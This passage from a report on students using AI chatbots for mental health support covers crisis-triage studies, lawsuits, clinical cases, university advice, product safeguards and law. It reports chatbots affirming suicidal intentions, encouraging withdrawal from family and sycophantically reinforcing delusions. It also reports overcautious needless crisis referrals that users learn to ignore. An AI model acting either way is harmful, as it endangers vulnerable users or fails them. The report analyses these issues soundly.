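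According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that some of that newer model's responses on these topics were worse than its predecessors'. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its own app, which would not automatically protect students using the same model through another company's service.

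Fable 5 nevertheless had the highest score for handling risk in K-Bench. A model can rank first on one test even when its developer finds that it has got worse, so a university choosing a chatbot shouldn't rely on a single score.

Among later models, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on tests of user wellbeing and related areas, and reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on its standard safety tests.

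### Missed danger and needless referrals

A chatbot can miss that a student can't keep himself safe tonight, or send a student to a crisis line when he is only angry with his housemate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors. For each of 112 invented cases, the chatbots chose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate help.

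The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, though in all 23 they still recommended an assessment within two days. Overstating urgency was much more common, accounting for 763 of their 786 mistakes and occurring in 53.8% of routine cases. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more.

Some of these mistakes are debatable, since pairs of clinicians chose the same level only 63% of the time. The messages were typically more than 500 words long and contained every relevant fact, which is probably more detail than a student writing at 2am would give.

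An invented example shows why it is hard to reduce the two errors at the same time. Suppose 10,000 students tell a chatbot that they feel low, and 100 of them are in immediate danger. The chatbot scores each message for danger from 0 to 10 and refers the student to a crisis service if the score is high enough.

| Score needed for a referral | Students in danger referred | Students in danger missed | Other students referred |
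|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 30 | 198 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 2,970 |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 means the chatbot refers 20 more students in danger, but it also makes about 40 needless referrals for each of them. Lowering it again, to 3, adds only eight more students in danger, with almost 250 needless referrals for each. At a threshold of 3, 97% of the students the chatbot refers are not in immediate danger.

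Missing a warning sign could lead to a death, which is a strong reason for chatbots to give a crisis number at the slightest sign of danger. But students who keep getting the number when they want to talk about a break-up may learn to ignore it, or stop mentioning how bad they feel. Users' complaints about bare referrals suggest that giving the number does much less harm when it comes at the end of a thoughtful reply.

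The trade-off can be eased somewhat. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that adjusting how each chatbot's ratings translated into urgency levels improved accuracy without missing more emergencies. A chatbot can also ask what someone means. If Callum writes that he can't take any more, a direct question about whether he is thinking of suicide may reveal whether he is in danger or fed up with chores. The weak scores for exploring risk are therefore especially important, since better questions could reduce both errors.

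Vowels and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots usually can't verify where a user is, contact a local service or confirm that the person received help, even if the referral itself is perfect.

### Lawsuits over deaths and severe distress

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

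Both accounts of the referrals could be partly right. A chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still write something harmful in between, which is one reason counting referrals is a poor measure of safety.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just completed a master's degree at Texas A&M University, sued OpenAI in November 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family and affirmed his suicidal intentions during a final conversation that lasted hours. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it was reviewing the claims and that it trains ChatGPT to guide distressed people towards support.

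More families sued OpenAI in 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's death. In *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026), which may concern the same case, a parent claims that the chatbot did too little to prevent a suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death, which goes further than claiming that it failed to prevent one.

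In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over harm to users' mental health. Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, reports that the claims include negligence, product liability, invasion of privacy, and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide.

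The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) appears to cover the same 15-year-old's case. His father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to the boy's suicide. On 1 December 2026, the case was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. Coordination allows a court to manage similar cases together and is not a ruling on whether the claims are true.

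Peart and colleagues report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by several families over teenagers' suicides. A settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused the deaths. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge declined to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Such a ruling would have given the company a strong defence. As of 2025, courts had not decided how far developers are liable for what their chatbots write.

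### Clinical reports of delusions

Psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions grew during conversations with chatbots. In 2025, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. She came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, and its replies encouraged the idea. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but later relapsed.

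The woman had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The doctors could see from her conversations that the chatbot had reassured her that she wasn't crazy, but they couldn't tell whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. She might have developed a delusion about something else, or its replies might have turned a passing thought into a fixed belief.

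Sycophancy could plausibly cause this, since a person losing touch with reality needs someone to question their beliefs. In one of Iftikhar and colleagues' simulated sessions, a client believed her father wished she had never been born. The psychologists thought the model's sympathetic reply reinforced that belief.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a test in which fifteen models received the same scripted 30-day conversation, with a user whose delusions become steadily more serious. Because the script is fixed, the test can separate the chatbot's part in the conversation from the user's. The researchers recorded the day on which each model began to treat the beliefs as a possible clinical problem. The models followed four different patterns, so a vulnerable person's choice of chatbot could matter. The test can't show whether a real person would have believed any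 of the replies.

### What a single case can establish

One real conversation in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user is enough to show that its safeguards can fail. Chat records can also show how the failure developed, such as whether early replies were sensible and later ones were not. Investigators usually don't have this much detail about a person's private conversations. But lawyers choose which passages to quote in a complaint, so a fair reading needs the whole record.

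Cases can't show how often such failures happen. Thirty-three lawsuits are few compared with more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but most families would never sue, and many would never see the conversations. Reported cases can also increase because of publicity, even if harm hasn't increased.

Causation is harder still to establish, because so many people use chatbots. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's weekly users make up about 15% of the world's population. If they died by suicide at the average rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on them, about 2,000 of them would die by suicide each week. This estimate is very rough, because users differ from other people in age and country. Some people will therefore confide in a chatbot shortly before they die even if it makes no difference. This doesn't rule out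 that the chatbot made a difference in a particular case.

Cases where a chatbot helps someone in danger leave much less evidence than cases of harm. If a student feels suicidal, talks to a chatbot and goes to sleep, there is no inquest, lawsuit or hospital record, and she may never tell anyone. Surveys can find some of these people. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Maples and colleagues found that 30 credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts.

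Peart and colleagues cite a poll of 2,000 British adults by the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of those users, 20% (about 150 people) said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% (about 67 people) said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Comparing the first and last figures doesn't show whether chatbots helped more people than they harmed, because a potential crisis might have passed without help, the thoughts might have come anyway, and anyone who died could not answer the poll.

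## What universities, companies and lawmakers have done

Universities have published advice, companies have added crisis links and alerts, and American states have restricted AI therapy and companion chatbots. Most of these measures are less than two years old, and there is very little evidence on whether any of them helps students.

### Advice from Bath and Edinburgh

The University of Bath recommends talking to a qualified person, but it doesn't tell students to avoid chatbots altogether. It gives six rules to those who use one:

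- Use it to reflect and think through options, but don't let it make important decisions.
- Check its advice, and take anything about medication, diagnosis, self-harm, eating, substance use, trauma or abuse to a professional.
- Leave out names, addresses, student numbers and anything else you wouldn't want a company to keep.
- Remember that it can sound convincing when it is wrong, and may not ask the questions it needs to understand you.
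- Notice how it affects you. If you feel more anxious, dependent, ashamed or isolated, talk to a person.
- Keep people involved.

Bath suggests using AI to prepare for a meeting with an academic adviser, put feelings into words, organise a busy week, or get general ideas for sleep and relaxation. It rules out using AI as a therapist, in a crisis, or to decide whether help is urgent. Beth's question about sleeping before her exams would be fine, but Dina's weekly "therapy" and Ewan's message in a crisis would not. Callum's venting at 2am falls somewhere in between.

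Bath also tells students who are thinking about harming themselves not to use AI at all. This is sensible because chatbots respond so unevenly, but it may be the hardest rule to follow, since some people confide in a chatbot at that point because they can't face telling anyone they know. For them, Bath lists phone and text services that are open all night. It also warns that it doesn't monitor students' private use of AI, so it can't step in when a chatbot gives unsafe advice.

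The University of Edinburgh published its own guidance in June 2026. The two universities agree on most of the risks but differ in several ways:

| Topic | Bath | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| How much to tell a chatbot | Leave out highly personal or identifiable information | Give as much relevant detail as possible, but consider what is private |
| Benefits | Help with low-risk needs such as planning and reflection | Also a way around waiting times, cost and stigma |
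| Purpose-built chatbots | Wellness apps alone can't meet mental health needs | Usually better grounded in clinical evidence, but check them first |
| Advice for staff | None in the student guide | Don't suggest that a student stop using AI immediately |

Students can easily reconcile the advice on detail in simple cases, since they can describe their exams and sleep without saying who they are. This is harder when the problem involves a flatmate or a parent, because a useful answer may depend on personal details about that person.

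Edinburgh's checklist for choosing a chatbot covers whether clinicians have tested it, whether people with mental health problems helped develop it, and how it handles data. Edinburgh admits this information may be hard to find. It also suggests telling a chatbot to use only NHS-approved information, but warns that the answer may still be wrong.

Some of Edinburgh's warnings go further than the evidence. The university says generative AI can't effectively detect suicide risk, but when researchers told models to look for suicidal statements, the best models did better than the clinicians' average. It also says chatbot use is addictive because it causes bursts of dopamine, although the studies that followed users over time found small and inconsistent effects.

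Edinburgh gives its staff more useful advice, which is to consider why the student prefers AI, explain the risks kindly and offer human support alongside the chatbot. Many students already hide their chatbot use from their therapists, and staff who tell them to stop would probably make them more secretive.

Neither university cites any test of whether its guidance changes what students do. A student who is upset late at night is unlikely to look up the university's advice before opening ChatGPT.

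### What mental health advisers see

The University Mental Health Advisers Network surveyed its members about the 2024/25 academic year, and 128 of about 800 replied. According to Wonkhe, their most common observation about AI was that students used it like a counsellor or therapist, for anything from reassurance to managing anxiety. The network doesn't say how many members mentioned this. Because its members work with students already in difficulty, the survey can't show how common such use is among students in general.

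The advisers were unsure how to respond. They saw the value of a self-help tool but worried about students relying on it. One had heard of a student using AI as a form of self-harm and wrote, "I feel we are not really ahead of this". Another mentioned occasional stories of chatbots suggesting methods of suicide.

57% of members said their university had an AI policy or guidance for students, and 29% didn't know. Much of the guidance is about coursework, and it can itself cause distress. In the same year, 38% of members had supported students whose university had penalised them for using AI, including some who felt falsely accused.

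Phelan argues in *Higher education needs a plan in place for student “pastoral” use* that universities have focused on students' use of AI for essays and largely ignored those who turn to it for comfort. He wants counsellors and student services staff to help write AI strategies. This seems a reasonable first step, since the staff who most often see the problem say they don't know how to respond.

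### Who can read what a student says

In Britain, counsellors must normally keep what students say confidential. The main exceptions are when the student agrees to share it, when someone is at serious risk of harm, and when a court or the law requires disclosure. Crisis helplines work similarly. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that staff generally don't contact anyone else unless there is immediate and serious danger, and that even then they usually try to work with the caller first.

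A chatbot company has no such professional duty. Its own terms and data protection law determine what it may do with a conversation. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a setting that controls whether the company can use someone's data to improve its models. The setting is on by default for teenagers with linked parental accounts, according to *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Trained reviewers may also read a conversation if OpenAI's software flags a serious risk of suicide.

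Courts can demand chat records too. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep even deleted chats for several months, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Governments also ask for data, and Anthropic publishes reports on the requests it receives.

A court can order the release of a counsellor's notes as well as chat records, but the notes are usually a short summary, while a chat record contains everything the student typed.

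The exceptions to confidentiality can also protect students. A counsellor knows who the student is and can arrange help if the student is in danger. A chatbot usually can't, so a student who chooses one for its privacy may give up the chance that somebody will step in.

### A test of warnings and privacy promises

A chatbot could at least tell students about these limits before they start. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*. They asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and study pressure.

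The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 192. One group read only a basic description of the chatbot. The others also read a promise to protect their data, a warning that the chatbot couldn't replace professional care, or both. All the students then answered questions on scales from 1 to 5.

| Message | Calibrated trust | Risk of relying on it too much | Intention to seek professional help |
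|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| Privacy promise | 3.55 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| Warning | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.77 |
| Both | 3.98 | 2.42 | 3.96 |

"Calibrated trust" means having confidence in the chatbot as a limited tool while knowing what it can't do. The two messages together raised it by 0.64 points, more than the 0.36 expected from adding their separate effects.

The warning raised students' intention to seek professional help by 0.50 points on average, or about 0.7 standard deviations, and didn't put them off the chatbot. The privacy promise raised that intention by only 0.12 points.

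These effects are on students' stated intentions, which are weak evidence of what they would actually do. Students read a warning to contact a professional if their distress became severe, then answered a question about whether they would, so some may have repeated what they had just read. Saying yes is also easier than getting help, which requires a student in real distress to find the number, overcome any shame and perhaps wait several weeks.

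The students also saw the message only once. Someone who sees the same warning every night will probably stop reading it. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the messages in a working chatbot and recording whether users click on help links or take up a referral.

### Safeguards in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The main general-purpose chatbots all refer people to crisis services, but their other safeguards differ.

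| Safeguard | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | Local helplines, and encouragement to contact emergency services or someone trusted | A help panel, with a one-touch option to call, text or chat in a crisis | A banner with local helplines and a tool for making a safety plan |
| Age | Estimates users' ages and gives suspected under-18s a teen version | Extra protections for minors | Adults only, with a plan to block suspected minors |
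| Alerts to parents | Yes, if the accounts are linked | None in early November 2026 | Not applicable |
| Alerts to a trusted person | Optional for adults | Not mentioned in Google's April 2026 update | Not mentioned in Anthropic's crisis support guide |

OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use it. If it mistakes an adult student for a teenager, the student can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. Anthropic looks for "subtle signs" that a user is under 18, according to heise online's *Youth protection*.

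Parents with linked accounts can set hours when their child can't use ChatGPT. They can also receive alerts about self-harm or possible disordered eating, but they can't read the conversations. Schenck (2026) reports in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Google appeared to be building similar alerts for Gemini.

All of OpenAI's parental controls end when the user turns 18, which is about when many students leave home. An adult can instead choose one trusted contact, who must accept within a week. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens next:

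1. Software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. Trained reviewers look at the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message without any of the conversation.

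The feature could help students who find it hard to ask for help, but they have to set it up beforehand, and those who are afraid of burdening people may be the least likely to do so. An hour is also a long time in an emergency, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

The trusted contact feature doesn't work in ChatGPT Edu, the version sold to universities, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. A student who has set up a trusted contact on her personal account would therefore not have this protection if she confided in ChatGPT through her university account.

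Google updated Gemini's crisis features in April 2026 as lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm mounted (KQED, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*). Once Gemini recognises a possible crisis, the option to contact a helpline stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). Anthropic says a separate, smaller model scans conversations and triggers Claude's banner, which doesn't reappear for about two hours. Keeping the link visible makes it easier to find later but is more likely to annoy someone who isn't in danger. The companies give no evidence on which approach works better.

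Outside tests have had mixed results. Common Sense Media found that most of the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens failed, and that parents got no alert when testers talked about self-harm and suicide (KQED, *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*). The group rated the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Claude did better on crises, offering crisis resources and holding firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject (Common Sense Media, 2026). The group still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it often misjudges when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to help.

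These tests were about teenagers, and most university students are adults. OpenAI's announcement gives no results for Trusted Contact, such as how many alerts led someone to check on a friend.

### Chatbots as a bridge to other help

Schleider and Morris (2026) argue in *Debate* that companies rely too much on refusals and crisis numbers. They think young people will keep confiding in chatbots whatever adults advise, and that a referral alone can feel dismissive. But they don't want chatbots to act as therapists, because long, unpredictable conversations can reinforce harmful beliefs or create dependence.

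One proposal is for chatbots to connect users with forms of help that researchers have already tested. If a student told a chatbot that she felt hopeless, it would detect her distress and offer her a short, structured exercise outside the conversation. These exercises are called single-session interventions because each is designed to be useful even if the person never returns. The student could then move on to a counsellor or another service if she needed more help.

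Some good evidence supports the exercises themselves. In one randomised study on social media, people who received an enhanced crisis response were more than twice as likely to use the resources it offered as people who got only a standard crisis-line message, and they also became less hopeless. This study is better evidence than the experiment with warnings because it measured what people did. In a large trial of adolescents with symptoms of depression, two online sessions reduced those symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive alternative.

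A later study of 12 such exercises in American adults found that most had immediate benefits, but only two still reduced depression after four weeks. A company would therefore need to choose carefully, because a short, structured exercise doesn't necessarily have lasting effects.

None of these studies tested the whole process, from a chatbot detecting that someone needs help to that person completing an exercise. The chatbot may miss distress that a person reveals gradually. Someone who is confiding in a chatbot may also not want to stop and do an exercise, and might see the offer as another way of sending them elsewhere.

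The closest tool in use to what Schleider and Morris propose may be Claude's link to a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The plan takes about five minutes to make, and Anthropic doesn't pass on anything from the conversation. The tool comes from Koko, a non-profit that Morris runs. Koko has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI, and Schleider and Morris worked on some of the studies they cite. Independent researchers should therefore test the proposal, although these ties don't make it wrong.

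In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, the Jed Foundation supports the idea that AI can lead people to care but doubts that current chatbots do so. In its survey with Surgo Health, about a third of young people who had used AI for their mental health said it had not prompted them to seek professional care, though some may not have needed such care. But about a third also had no other source of support, far more than the 8% among English pupils who used AI for support.

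The foundation also points out that companies have an incentive to keep people talking to their chatbots, and that directing people to human help is useless if none is available. A chatbot that persuades a student to see a counsellor has helped her only a little if she must then wait six weeks. A short exercise could help somewhat during the wait, but universities would still need enough counsellors.

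### American laws

There is no American federal law on AI therapy. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide on an app maker's website, lists six states with laws aimed directly at it. Vermont passed its law in June 2026, and the other five are:

| State | In force from | Main rule | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies can't sell what users type | Up to $2,500 |
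| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies can't present AI as a therapist or program it specifically to provide mental health care | Up to $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Nobody can offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Almost the same as Illinois | No set amount |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody can advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

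*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado and Maine but not Utah, which allows such chatbots. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

The Illinois law also bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and requires them to get written consent before using it on recorded sessions.

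These laws cover what companies and clinicians offer or advertise, so a student in Chicago can still tell ChatGPT about her anxiety. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy. The strictest rules therefore apply mainly to products built for mental health, while most students use general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT.

Laws on companion chatbots are more relevant to how students use AI. Moen counts 12 in 11 states, including California and New York. They require companies to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. California's original law has been in effect since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, and it exempts software used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so people may disagree about how far the law covers a general assistant like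 ChatGPT.

Schleider and Morris question the value of constant reminders that a chatbot isn't human. They know of no clear evidence that people are harmed because they mistake a chatbot for a person, or that the reminders make conversations safer. The case for the crisis referrals is stronger.

In September 2026, California enacted a stricter law for minors, named after Adam Raine. It will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. New York followed in October with new restrictions on how chatbots behave with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Because both laws are aimed at minors, they will do little for university students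 who are 18 or older.

### British rules and the withdrawal of Ash

In Britain, software can count as a medical device if the company behind it intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. The company must then meet safety and evidence requirements. ChatGPT doesn't count as a medical device just because people use it for mental health support.

The rules for wellbeing apps are less clear. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, report that the medicines regulator has guidance on digital mental health devices and is testing a new scheme for them, but has no dedicated route for AI wellbeing products that would clearly separate them from medical devices.

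Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies mainly to search engines and to services where users can see each other's content. The regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 that the act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they make. Chatbots that did neither fell outside the act as originally passed. In February 2026, the government announced plans to apply the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties could cover a reply that encourages suicide, but not one that merely gives poor advice.

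Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its purpose-built wellbeing chatbot, from the UK in January 2026 because it considered the rules too uncertain. Over the next two months, the company invited 7,415 recent users to take a survey about where they had gone for support since, and 393 (5.3%) responded.

Of those who named their main source of support, 27.1% chose general-purpose AI and 26.0% had not sought any support. Friends, family or a partner came next, at 16.4%, while 8.1% relied mainly on a private therapist and 4.9% on the NHS.

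Since the withdrawal, 157 people had used general-purpose AI for support. Of the 154 who said how often, 121 (78.6%) used it at least weekly, including 38 who used it daily. Most chose it because it was instantly available (78.3%) or cheap (73.9%), and only 18.5% because it seemed more helpful than the alternatives. Some complained that ChatGPT gave generic answers, did not retain earlier conversations or agreed with users too readily, though others found it as good as Ash.

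Stamatis and colleagues conclude that restricting purpose-built tools may push people towards general-purpose chatbots with fewer safeguards. This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The researchers didn't ask how often respondents had used ChatGPT before Ash disappeared, and many may have used both. Respondents had also used Ash much more than other users had, with a median of 10 sessions compared with two, so they probably missed it more. Only 12% of respondents were aged 18 to 24. Most of the paper's authors were affiliated with Slingshot AI, which would benefit from looser rules.

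It is also unclear how much these users lost when Ash was withdrawn. The trials of Ash that the researchers cite had no comparison group, and the one trial that compared ChatGPT with another purpose-built chatbot was too small to tell which was better. If Ash was safer or more effective than the chatbots people used next, its withdrawal may have left them worse off. The rules that made Ash's future uncertain did not apply to those chatbots.
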